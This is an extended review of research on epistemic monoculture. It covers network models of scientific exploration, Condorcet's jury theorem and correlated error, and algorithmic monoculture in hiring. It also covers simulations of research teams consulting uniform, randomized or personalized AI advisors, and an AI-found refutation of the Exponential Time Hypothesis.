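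Nobody in this example had bad luck or misleading data. Huang points out in *Landscapes and Bandits* that landscape models have many options whose values people learn exactly, while bandit models have few options and noisy results. Early sharing can do harm in both, so the danger doesn't come only from runs of unlucky trials.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman showed this in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007) by simulating people searching NK landscapes with 20 binary decisions, which give more than a million possible solutions. Each person copied the best solution among their contacts if it beat their own. Otherwise they tried changing one decision and kept the change if it helped. In efficient networks, which spread information quickly, scores rose fast but soon stopped rising because everyone had the same solution. Less efficient networks were behind at first but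 ended with better solutions. A group that needs a decent answer soon should therefore prefer the efficient network.

*Better than Best* (Wu 2023) found that a small change to the copying rule removes much of the harm. Wu compared two communities of 100 people who started with the same solutions and contacts. In one, people copied the best solution they could see. In the other, they copied a randomly chosen contact whose solution was better than their own. The first community led early on, but the second usually ended with higher scores because its members explored solutions close to several decent ones before they agreed on one. Adding connections considerably reduced the first community's final scores but hardly affected the second's.

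The second rule did better in every setting Wu tried where people copied less often than every round. When people copied every round, it sometimes did worse because they had too little time to explore around a solution before moving on. In a mixed community, those who copied the best had an early advantage and eventually shared in what the others had found. Wu notes that this leaves people with little incentive to follow the rule that helps the group.

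### Diverse problem-solvers

People can also differ in how they search. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated teams searching a ring of 2,000 solutions with random values. Each searcher has three step sizes. A searcher with steps of 1, 6 and 3 checks the solution one place ahead, then six ahead, then three, moves whenever the value is higher, and stops when no step helps. The next searcher continues from there. Teams of randomly chosen searchers found better solutions on average than teams of the searchers who did best alone.

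Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes that whenever one person gets stuck short of the best solution, someone else in the population can make progress. A large enough random team will therefore almost certainly include whoever is needed. The theorem compares this team with one that is effectively made up of copies of the best individual, who all get stuck in the same places. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem's conclusion is close to trivial given these assumptions, and that random selection, rather than diversity, explains the simulation's results.

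Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain it, if one measures diversity by the number of different step sizes in a team. Two members with steps of (1, 6, 3) and (6, 8, 9) have five different step sizes between them. The individually best members tend to share step sizes, so a team of them checks fewer solutions. Huang reports that in the same year, Patrick Grim and colleagues varied how rugged the landscape was. Diverse teams did better on rugged landscapes, and expert teams on smooth ones, where nearby solutions have similar values.

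Singer's reply seems to answer the objection about randomness, but Hong and Page's slogan that diversity trumps ability is too general. Huang adds that nobody in these models misjudges a solution's value, so a team gains nothing when two members check the same one. The models therefore leave out an advantage that similar colleagues have in real research, which is that they can check each other's judgments.

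Thompson's complaint about copies also applies differently to AI advice. The theorem is a poor guide to hiring because real experts aren't copies of one another, but a hundred people who closely follow the same AI model might come to resemble copies of one very able problem-solver.

### Experiments with people

People may not copy as mechanically as simulated scientists do, and experiments on communication have given mixed results. In 2008 Mason, Jones and Goldstone had groups search for high payoffs, and less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was harder.

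Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012). They ran 256 online sessions in which groups of 16 people searched a hidden map for oil. Each player could see the choices and earnings of three others, so no network had more links than another. The networks differed in how many steps news took to reach everyone. Mason and Watts chose a problem that theory suggested would favour slow networks, but groups in the faster ones did better. They attribute this to the players' decisions about when to explore and when to copy, which varied with the network. Zollman's survey lists this experiment among those in which limited information sometimes helped, which doesn't match the experiment's main result.

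In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) asked groups of six to develop a virtual remedy by combining ingredients. In some groups everyone could learn from everyone else, while in others each person had contact with only part of the group at a time. Fully connected groups quickly copied their most successful members and lost most of their variety. Partly connected groups produced more varied remedies, including complex ones that no fully connected group made. The task rewarded people for combining discoveries from separate lines of work, which a group could not do if it had kept only one line.

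Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer varied the timing of contact in *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (2018). Groups of three looked for the shortest route through a set of cities. Some people saw their partners' routes in every round, some in every third round and some never. Constant contact improved the average route but made groups less likely to find the shortest one. Groups with contact every third round found the shortest route about as often as people who worked apart, and their average route was about as good as with constant contact. In Wu's simulations, some time between rounds of copying also worked better.

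Average performance was better with some contact than with none, both in this experiment and in Mason and Watts's. The case for limiting contact is strongest when people must combine separate discoveries or when only the group's best result matters. But these experiments used short puzzles with immediate scores, and researchers may wait years to find out whether an approach was good.

### Copying theories that look successful

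That delay is important in the model in *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026). In most landscape models, people know exactly how good each solution is. In this one, simulated scientists can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data they have. Each theory is a small neural network that predicts the results of experiments. The scientists run experiments, exchange data and copy parts of theories that seem to be doing well. Because the world is simulated, Louis and Dubova could also measure how well each theory really described it.

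In 2,301 simulations with 20 to 200 scientists, a stronger preference among the scientists for theories that looked successful improved the worst quarter of theories and made the best quarter worse. The strength of this preference correlated with true quality at 0.36 for the worst theories and −0.57 for the best. For the average theory the correlation was only −0.05, so a study of average quality would have missed most of the effect.

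Scientists with a strong preference for success also made much more similar predictions. The typical distance between the predictions of scientists studying the same phenomena was 5.5, compared with 20.7 when the preference was weak. These scientists believed their theories had improved. Scientists overestimated their theories even when they learned nothing from one another, but copying successful colleagues made them overestimate their theories more.

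Whether it is worth losing the best theories to avoid the worst depends on what the field needs. Doctors choosing a treatment may be glad to avoid the worst theories. A field that hopes for a breakthrough loses more, but only if it can eventually recognise its best theory, which the scientists in this model often couldn't do.

### Where premise 1 holds

The premise is most plausible for hard problems, on which early results don't reliably identify the better option. In their simulations, Rosenstock and colleagues found that sharing did little harm in large groups because those groups gathered plenty of data. A hundred laboratories would count as a large group in these simulations, but if each can run only one small study every few years, they may still have too little evidence to avoid an early mistake.

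The premise also holds only if the evidence depends on what people choose to test, as in the bandit model. This is true in landscape models too, where nobody learns a solution's score until someone tries it.

How much harm a mistake does depends on how hard it is to reverse. In the simulations with 100 scientists, the complete network agreed 1,957 rounds sooner than the cycle but was wrong 0.88% of the time. If every round before agreement were a complete loss, a wrong consensus would have to last more than 220,000 rounds to justify the cycle's delay. That assumption overstates the harm of waiting, since many scientists in the cycle use the better method long before the last one adopts it. Still, a field has little reason to accept a long delay if it can restart work on B within a year, and more reason if the specialists in B have retired and their students have all trained on A.

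## Shared errors and the accuracy of the advisor

The premise that many readers will doubt first is premise 4, that the advisor's accuracy does not make up for the loss of diversity. If the advisor is right more often than the people who consult it, they each improve their judgment by agreeing with it, and the field as a whole would seem to be making progress. Few people think, for example, that geology would be better off if half of all geologists still rejected continental drift.

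The objection is correct about each person, but a group can get worse even when every member gets better. Whether this happens depends on the advisor's accuracy and on correlated error, the tendency of several judges to be wrong on the same cases.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied groups that settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. He assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that members err independently. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each member's chance of being right is instead below one half, adding members makes the right verdict less likely.

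Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three judges is right when all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which happens about 65% of the time. With 101 judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time, although each judge is still right only 60% of the time.

Independence here means that if one judge gets a case wrong, the others are no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. Two judges who have never met may not be independent if they learned from the same misleading textbook.

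A simple formula shows how much correlation costs. Score each judge 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let v be the variance of one judge's score. The average score of n judges has variance v/n if they are independent, but v/n × (1 + (n−1)r) if the errors of any two have correlation r. That is the variance one would get from a smaller number of independent judges, which statisticians call the effective number:

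n / (1 + (n−1)r)

With r = 0.5, a hundred judges count as about two independent ones. With r = 0.1, they count as about nine, and even a million would count as fewer than ten, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. The formula describes how much the judges' average varies, so it is only a rough guide to how often a majority is right.

### When the judges consult the same advisor

If the 101 judges all follow an advisor that is right 90% of the time, each judge's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, because the majority is now wrong whenever the advisor is.

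People usually follow advice only some of the time. Suppose each judge follows the advisor with probability d and otherwise judges alone, with a 0.6 chance of being right. When the advisor is wrong, a judge is right only by ignoring it and judging correctly, which has probability 0.6 × (1−d). A majority can be expected to be right despite the advisor's mistake only if this probability is above one half, so d must be below one sixth.

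| Chance of following the advisor (d) | Each judge right | Majority right when the advisor is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 62% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.10 | 63% | 79% | 98% |
| 1/6 | 65% | 50% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 16% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 75% | almost never | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | never | 90% |

A little reliance on the advisor makes the group slightly more accurate, since the advisor adds information and the judges can still outvote it. Once each judge follows the advisor half the time, the group is no more accurate than the advisor alone.

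An advisor that is right 99% of the time is more accurate than the independent majority, which is right 98% of the time, so in that case the objection to premise 4 succeeds. But the majority in a larger group of 201 independent judges would be right about 99.8% of the time. A large enough group would outperform any imperfect advisor, though such large, independent groups may not exist in practice.

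The threshold of one sixth applies to a group that votes once, or to outsiders who rely on the majority opinion of a field. The hundred laboratories with two hypotheses can rely on the advisor much more, because a minority working on the right hypothesis can produce evidence that persuades the rest. If each laboratory has a 50% chance of following a mistaken advisor, about thirty still work on the correct hypothesis. If that chance is 95% (d = 0.95), about three do, and there is a 5% chance that none does. Three may be enough if their results are clear and the other laboratories read them, but probably not if the evidence is as noisy as in Zollman's simulations.

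### Judges who already share mistakes

All these figures assume that people would make independent mistakes without the advisor. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a defence of shared algorithms. They cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. An applicant who meets ten managers with these biases doesn't get ten independent assessments.

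Suppose one question in five is misleading, and each judge is right 20% of the time on those and 70% on the rest. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. The majority is right about 80% of the time, because it gets almost all of the ordinary questions right and almost all of the misleading ones wrong. The correlation between any two judges' errors is only one sixth, but it reduces the 101 judges to an effective number of about six, and adding more judges of the same kind would not help.

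The advisor that is right 90% of the time now makes both the majority and each judge more accurate. Premise 4 is therefore weakest in fields where everyone has the same training and blind spots.

An advisor's usefulness also depends on which questions it gets wrong. If its mistakes all fall on questions that mislead people too, then on one question in ten the advisor and the human majority are both wrong, and no disagreement alerts anyone to the error. If its mistakes all fall on other questions, the two disagree on three questions in ten, and one of them is right every time. The advisor is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second it is far more useful to people who investigate disagreements. People who simply replace their judgment with the advisor's lose this advantage. Asking several AI models may not restore it, because Hedden and Raghavan expect algorithms trained on overlapping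 data to make many of the same mistakes.

### Better advice and worse choices

Condorcet's judges have no reason to care how their colleagues vote. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) instead studies firms that compete for the same people. It finds that each firm can have good reason to adopt a shared algorithm that leaves them all worse off.

"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

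The problem appears in a small example with three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to any firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (Both follow the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for the humans and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

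| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and get 1.236 each. If both had kept their own evaluators, each would have got 1.241.

When both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire always gets the second name on the list. If it made its own ranking, its first choice would often still be available, and that choice would reflect an independent assessment of the candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though it leaves them jointly worse off. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top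 candidate is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

The loss in the example is only about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which measures the loss in this kind of market, concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". Hedden and Raghavan also think firms that can choose their sources of information will lose only modestly, because a firm gains an advantage by finding good candidates the shared algorithm overlooks. They cite a proof that, in a more general setting, firms pursuing their own interests achieve at least half the best possible value. Losing half would still be serious, but they say the loss can be much smaller outside unusual cases.

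A shared algorithm can also concentrate its mistakes on the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) calls this outcome homogenization and defines it as the extent to which particular people or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker. If five employers each reject a fifth of applicants, about one applicant in 3,000 is rejected by all five when the decisions are independent, compared with one in five when the employers all use the same system.

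In tests on standard datasets, Bommasani and colleagues found that decision-makers who shared training data reliably produced more of these repeated rejections. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended considerably on the method of adaptation. This suggests that two research groups could build tools on the same model and still get somewhat different advice.

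Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is usually fixed, so a shared algorithm leaves as many people unemployed as separate ones do. Similarly, if every research funder used the same model to rank proposals, just as many proposals would go unfunded, since funders would still spend their budgets. But the rejected proposals might then have more in common, and if the model underrated an unusual hypothesis, no funder would rank it higher.

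### Exploring with shared information

Unlike a job candidate, a hypothesis can be chosen by a hundred laboratories at once. Hedden and Raghavan model this case as a bandit problem, and they find the objection to monoculture most convincing here. People arrive one at a time and pick whichever of two options has the better average so far. In one version, everyone sees all earlier results. In the other, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results. An outside observer then pools all the data and picks the option with the better average. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, the observer picks the wrong option more often when everyone saw all earlier results.

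In this model, unlike in Zollman's, a community can succeed without anyone agreeing, so the result shows that early sharing can worsen the community's evidence as well as its consensus.

They also give reasons why the harm may be smaller in practice. A few people who ignore the recommendations can do enough exploring for everyone. Competition may also help. Only one drug company can patent a given compound, which discourages the others from pursuing it even if the same algorithm ranks it first for all of them. Scientists who want to be first to a discovery have a similar reason to avoid crowded topics.

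Their most interesting suggestion is to pool the separate judgments in one shared advisor. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms made the best hires when they all used the average of many independent estimates. Firms with separate estimates did almost as well, and firms that shared a single estimate did worst. In a repeated version, in which firms learned how their past choices had turned out, the pooled advisor again led to the best hires and left the community about as well informed as separate estimates did.

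A language model trained on the writing of millions of people may not be a pooled advisor of this kind, because a model that tends to produce common continuations could lose the minority views that make pooling valuable. Hedden and Raghavan themselves warn that pooling may be impractical, since someone still has to collect the independent judgments. If people stop forming their own judgments because the advisor is good, there will be no new ones to pool.

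### Answers that people can check

So far the judges have had to accept or reject advice without knowing whether it was right. But in mathematics, a proof that passes a check is correct however unreliable its source. In October 2026, for example, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that many computer scientists had relied on for almost thirty years.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. There are n switches and a list of rules, each naming a position for three of them. A setting of the switches satisfies a rule if at least one of those three is in its named position, and the task is to find out whether any setting satisfies every rule. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so trying them all takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that clever methods can slow this growth but it remains exponential, meaning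 that there is some constant c above 0 such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the hypothesis is false. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The new method takes a number of steps whose exponent grows like n × log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. OpenAI also supplied a proof for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Anthropic soon published its own refutation.

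Gasarch had called the hypothesis "widely believed" in a note he wrote two years earlier and published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He gave little reason beyond his own opinion and many people's failure to find a faster method. Anthropic's AI also refuted two similar assumptions he had favoured, one about finding three numbers that add up to zero and one about shortest routes through a network.

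A thousand failed attempts are strong evidence only if people tried different things, or at least kept trying. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which makes the reputation self-fulfilling. Melanie Matchett Wood made a related point about a different conjecture that OpenAI's AI had overturned. She thinks mathematicians made limited progress on it because they believed it was true, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Both describe something like lock-in, and an AI model ended it in these cases, so a shared advisor can break a consensus as well as create one.

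Nobody had to weigh the model's track record against that of the experts who disagreed with it, but people still had to check that the statement Lean verified was the one they cared about. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the statement correctly expressed the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that the method does no better than trying every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules, far more than any computer could store. The refutation therefore changes what computer scientists can assume but gives them no faster way to solve real puzzles.

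A checked proof can also be hard to learn from. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo called the first version OpenAI sent completely unreadable. He, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to study it, and their team produced a clearer version before publication. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another a month later. People with different ways of thinking still had plenty to contribute after the advisor had settled the question.

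When answers are easy to check, an advisor can be useful without being accurate. If it finds a correct proof in one attempt out of twenty, a hundred attempts will include at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time, and the checker will discard the failures. But this assumes that the attempts are independent. An advisor that makes the same mistake every time will never find a correct proof, so variety in its answers can matter more than its average accuracy.

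Few fields have such a checker. Even in mathematics, formal checking can be laborious. Fortnow complains in *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that facts too obvious to mention on paper can be very hard to express in Lean. This limit may not last, because OpenAI had released a Lean proof of his main example of a result without one before he published the post. The hundred laboratories can't submit hypothesis A to a proof checker at all. The only test is the research itself, which may take years and happens only if some of them choose to do it. Checking proofs also doesn't show which problems deserve mathematicians' time, so an advisor whose proofs are all correct could still lead them all to work on the same few topics.

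## Simulated research communities that consult an AI

A field can become narrower even if its AI tools make no mistakes. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, compare this danger to monoculture in farming, where growing a single crop is efficient but one disease can ruin the harvest. They fear that AI tools will make one approach so productive that it crowds out the others.

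Messeri and Crockett, an anthropologist and a psychologist, describe two forms of scientific monoculture. In a monoculture of knowing, researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools, so their work becomes more alike. Similarly, when social scientists moved their studies online, they came to rely more on asking people about their behaviour and less on observing it, because questionnaires are easy to put on a website. In a monoculture of knowers, a single standpoint shapes the research. This could happen if AI models replaced human participants or peer reviewers, because people may take a model's answers to be neutral when they reflect its developers and training data.

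Scientists in a monoculture of knowing may not notice it. They may have what Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of exploratory breadth, the belief that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. A large number of new results makes this mistake easier to make, and so does using other people's tools, because a team that adopts a tool also adopts dozens or even hundreds of its developers' decisions, most of which the team can't see.

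This is a plausible account of how a field could narrow without its researchers realising it, but it doesn't show how much the field would lose. Farmers grow single crops because the yields are usually worth the risk, and the same might be true of research with AI. Simulations can help because a modeller can run the same community with and without an AI and compare the results.

### What an advisor can do in a model

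The modeller must first decide whether the AI relays everyone's results, supplies a common starting belief, or recommends an action. A real AI may do all three in one conversation, but each affects a community differently.

An advisor that relays results turns a sparse network into a complete one, and full sharing led the three scientists in the earlier example to drop the better treatment for good. The danger there arises because people's beliefs affect what they test next. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that pools beliefs in a model in which beliefs don't affect what people test. Each person receives one piece of evidence at the start and then only averages other people's opinions, so nobody can stop exploring too early. Pooling can still do harm by giving some people's evidence too much weight. The paper proves that replacing several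 specialist advisors, each covering one topic, with one general advisor makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic.

An advisor that gives everyone the same starting belief can prevent exploration before anyone has results to share. Suppose the three scientists initially estimate method B's success rate at 0.35, 0.40 and 0.55. Method A is known to work half the time, so only the third scientist would try B, which would produce some evidence about it. Now suppose all three first ask an AI model and adopt its estimate of 0.49. B's true rate is 0.6, so the model is closer to the truth than the scientists were on average. But its estimate is below A's success rate, so nobody tries B or finds out that it is better.

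Correct information can have a similar effect, according to *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024). In its laboratory experiment, which studied shared data, not AI, participants learned the value of one project that was attractive but not the best. They then earned less and made fewer breakthroughs because more of them left the exploring to others.

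An advisor that recommends actions can change what people test without changing what they believe. A laboratory might still think hypothesis B is more likely than A but work on A because the advisor recommended it. The advisor could also divide the work sensibly by sending some laboratories to A and others to B, which laboratories find hard to do for themselves. Whether its recommendations reduce diversity therefore depends on whether every laboratory gets the same one.

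### A hundred teams and an AI

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated an AI that recommends actions to 100 research teams on an NK landscape. Their example is a search for a drug to treat a neglected disease. Each team makes 20 yes-or-no decisions about matters such as which software to use for prediction, which animals to test on and how to involve patients in trials. The AI can advise only on the ten computational decisions.

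Each team starts with random settings for all 20 decisions. It also has a specialization, a random set of 5, 10 or 15 decisions with which it can experiment unaided. In every round, a team does one of three things:

- Copy: with a probability of 10% in the main simulations, it looks at its neighbours in a random network and adopts all 20 decisions of the most successful one, if they are better than its own.
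- Query: if it doesn't copy, it asks the AI with a probability called the use rate, which ranges from 12.5% to 87.5%, and takes the advice if it would improve the team's score.
- Explore: otherwise, it changes one random decision within its specialization and keeps the change if its score rises.

Copying, querying and exploring each take a full round, even if they produce nothing. At a use rate of 50%, a team spends 10% of its time copying, 45% querying and 45% exploring.

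In the basic version, the AI gives uniform advice, recommending the ten computational decisions of the community's highest-scoring team to anyone who asks. This resembles copying, except that the AI can see every team and passes on only half of what the best one does. The computational decisions may work only in combination with the other half.

The earlier example of a laboratory with old or new versions of its instrument, sample preparation and analysis shows why that matters. Suppose the best laboratory has all three new versions and scores 0.90, and the AI, which can advise only on analysis, recommends the new analysis to every laboratory. A laboratory that already has the new instrument and preparation rises from 0.47 to 0.90 if it accepts. A laboratory with only old versions would fall from 0.60 to 0.37, so it rejects the advice and wastes a round.

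How often this happens depends on modularity, which measures how separable the AI's part of the problem is from the rest. In the main simulations, the value of each decision depends on ten settings, its own and those of nine other decisions. Modularity is the share of these dependencies that stay within the same half of the problem. At a modularity of 1, the computational decisions depend only on one another, so a good set of them is good for every team. At 0.8, an average of two of the ten dependencies cross between the halves, and at 0.6, four do.

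### What uniform advice did

Fazelpour and colleagues compared communities that differed only in whether they had the AI, running 1,000 simulations for each setting. They measured success by the average score after the teams had agreed. Nearly all communities settled on a single solution, with or without the AI, so the average was also the highest score among a community's teams. To measure diversity, they counted the decisions on which two teams differed, averaged that count over all pairs of teams, and added up the averages over the whole run.

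Uniform advice reduced diversity in every setting, by 25% on average. At a modularity of 0.8 or more, it still reliably improved the final solution when teams used it at low to moderate rates. At 0.7 or less, it made little difference at best, and did harm at high use rates. Diversity fell more at high modularity, where advice helped, than at low modularity. A fall in diversity is therefore a poor measure of harm, even within this model, because some of the fall came from teams agreeing on good solutions.

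The AI's benefits also changed over time. In the first tenth of the rounds, uniform advice raised scores substantially, whatever the teams' specializations. By the end, a small gain remained in communities whose teams could each explore only 5 of the 20 decisions, but the early gain often turned into a loss where teams could explore 15. The more capable teams would have found good solutions on their own given more time, so agreeing early hurt them more. Researchers who judged such an AI by its first few years in their field might conclude that it was a success, even if it did harm later.

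Fazelpour and colleagues identify two ways in which uniform advice does harm. The first is premature convergence, in which many teams accept the AI's advice and so adopt the same computational decisions before anyone has found better ones. Teams do much the same when they copy each other constantly in Lazer and Friedman's simulations. This is most likely when modularity and use are both high. The second is wasted queries. When modularity is low, teams reject most of the advice because it doesn't suit their other decisions, but they still lose rounds they could have used to explore. They discover fewer new solutions, so their neighbours have less to copy.

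The distinction matters because wasted queries can hurt a community even if its members never follow the AI's advice. Someone who looked for harm only in cases where researchers followed AI recommendations would miss this. But a query in the model takes as long as an experiment, while asking a language model a question takes minutes and testing a drug in animals can take months. A rejected suggestion therefore probably wastes much less time in practice, unless a team has to run an experiment to find out that the suggestion was bad.

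A simulation in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) supports the view that uniform guidance can fail without making people more alike. It models 100 firms with 48 decisions each. The firms learn from a catalogue of practices that recur among the most successful firms, though the catalogue is only loosely analogous to an AI model. In one version, each firm picks the entry that suits it best. In another, every firm that consults the catalogue must adopt the entry with the most support among the leading firms.

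The compulsory version led to slightly worse solutions, but it made firms more varied: two firms differed on an average of 22.6 decisions, up from 18.1. The popular practice suited most firms poorly, and each compensated in its own way, so the added variety did not benefit them.

When firms could choose for themselves, the catalogue preserved more variety than copying did. Over the second half of the simulation, the average number of different solutions among the 100 firms fell from 98.0 to 83.9 when firms copied the best firm they could see, and from 97.5 to 91.5 when they chose from the catalogue. The catalogue users also found better solutions by the end, though they had no detectable lead halfway through. Almirall and Tucci caution that the two versions differ in several respects, so the shared source itself may not explain the difference. Still, the result shows that people can consult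 the same source without quickly becoming the same, provided that they judge what suits them and the source offers more than one answer.

### Randomized and personalized advice

If uniform advice makes teams agree too soon, varying it could help. Fazelpour and colleagues tested an AI that picks a random team from the top tenth and recommends that team's computational decisions. They also tested a personalized AI, which considers all 20 of a team's decisions and recommends the one computational change that would most improve the team's score.

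Randomizing the advice helped only where uniform advice already did. When the two halves of the problem were fully separable, randomized advice preserved the benefits of uniform advice even at high use rates and slightly outperformed the personalized AI at every use rate. In that case, several sets of computational decisions can work well regardless of a team's other decisions, so recommending the second-best or fifth-best set does little harm. At low modularity, randomized advice ranged from useless to harmful, because a random choice among ten successful teams doesn't help someone whose circumstances resemble none of theirs. Randomizing also reduced diversity compared with having no AI.

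Personalized advice improved the final solution across a much wider range of problems, including those where uniform advice did harm. When teams used it sparingly, their diversity was about the same as without the AI, or slightly higher. Teams with different starting points received different suggestions, some about decisions outside their specializations that they could not have explored alone.

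The AI helped least when the problem was fully separable, meaning that its two halves were independent. Fazelpour and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, the AI looks only one step ahead. A team that always takes the best single change climbs to the nearest local peak, whereas a team exploring alone takes any improvement it finds and may end up somewhere better. Wu's simulations of copying showed a similar benefit from choosing a better option instead of the best. Second, teams may spend too much time on the computational half. They learn nothing about the other half by improving it, and each query uses a round they could have spent on decisions the AI can't help with.

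Further tests supported both explanations. An AI that could recommend the best pair of changes did better than one limited to a single change, and in some conditions its advantage grew with modularity. Both versions also helped more when about three-quarters of each team's specialization lay in the half that the AI couldn't reach, and less when the teams' expertise overlapped with the AI's. This suggests that a community gets more from an AI if its members move to work the AI can't do. However, the simulations assigned people to that work from the start, so they didn't account for retraining.

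Besides attending to the user's circumstances, the personalized AI changes one decision where the uniform AI replaces ten, and it can suggest settings that no team has tried. To separate these effects, Fazelpour and colleagues added an AI that recommends another team's ten computational decisions, but chooses the team whose decisions would work best with the user's other ten. This AI did much better than the uniform one, so attention to circumstances explains much of the benefit.

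However, the uniform AI is given only which team is ahead, while both personalized versions are given the exact score a team would get from a combination it has never tried. The version that borrows from other teams needs 99 of these predictions for every query. No existing AI model can make such predictions for a research programme whose experiments nobody has run. Encouragingly, when Fazelpour and colleagues made the single-change AI recommend a random change some of the time, it did only slightly worse. But random mistakes are easy to reject in this simulation, and they don't push every team in the same direction, as a real AI's mistakes might. The results are best read as showing how much good knowledge of each team's situation would help.

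For all types of AI, success rose and then fell as teams used it more. Fazelpour and colleagues suggest that each team might gain from querying more often than is good for the community, but they didn't test this, since their teams don't choose how often to query.

### An earlier model of the same question

Three of the same people had reached a gloomier conclusion about uniform advice in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues), presented at a 2025 conference. In its model, the AI can advise on only 4 of 20 decisions, and each decision depends on five others. The personalized AI tries all 16 possible settings of those four decisions and recommends the best for each researcher. The uniform AI passes on the settings of a top performer.

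The simulations modelled two of the uses of AI that Messeri and Crockett describe. An "Oracle" digests the literature, and researchers consult it when they would otherwise have learned from colleagues. A "Quant" analyses data, and researchers consult it when they would otherwise have explored. In both cases, communities that received uniform advice settled on inferior solutions. Those that received it from the Quant did worst of all, whatever the settings.

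Uniform advice helps under some conditions in the later model, and the difference from the earlier model is probably due to modularity. The earlier model links decisions at random, and of the five other decisions that affect each computational decision, fewer than one on average is itself computational. By the later paper's measure, the AI's part of the problem in the earlier model has a modularity of only about 0.3, well below the lowest value in the later simulations, so uniform advice had little chance of succeeding.

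Personalized advice also did less well in the earlier model, where communities that used it did best when they queried at a rate of 25%. At 75%, they again settled on inferior solutions, and in the Quant version they did worse than communities without AI. The AI gave large improvements early on, but later it had almost nothing to add about its four decisions, and researchers who kept asking had little time to explore the other sixteen. On a more rugged landscape, where each decision depended on ten others, frequent queries to the personalized AI helped. The right amount of use therefore depends on the problem, and neither model gives a rate that a real field could adopt.

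At the higher query rate, the most successful community was one in which only half the researchers had the personalized AI. O'Brien and colleagues think this community benefited from the AI's early discoveries, which spread by copying, while the researchers without the AI kept exploring after it ran out of suggestions. This fits Hedden and Raghavan's argument that a minority who ignore a shared algorithm can do enough exploring for everyone. The researchers without the AI also gained, because they could copy what the AI users found.

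### What the simulated teams can see

Every team in these models knows immediately whether advice would improve its score, so bad advice only wastes a round. In real research, a team may not discover for years that a recommended method was unsuitable, and it is most likely to ask for advice on matters it can't judge for itself. Fazelpour and colleagues therefore expect inappropriate advice to do more damage than their simulations show.

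*From Individual to Social Imitation* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026), a companion paper to the catalogue study, compared firms that test whether a practice suits them before adopting it with firms that adopt it blindly. Firms that adopted blindly from a shared catalogue never did better than firms that copied part of one successful firm. Firms that tested several practices did better than blind adopters when decisions were highly interdependent, as long as their tests were at least moderately informative. Shared advice therefore seems much less useful to people who can't tell whether it suits them.

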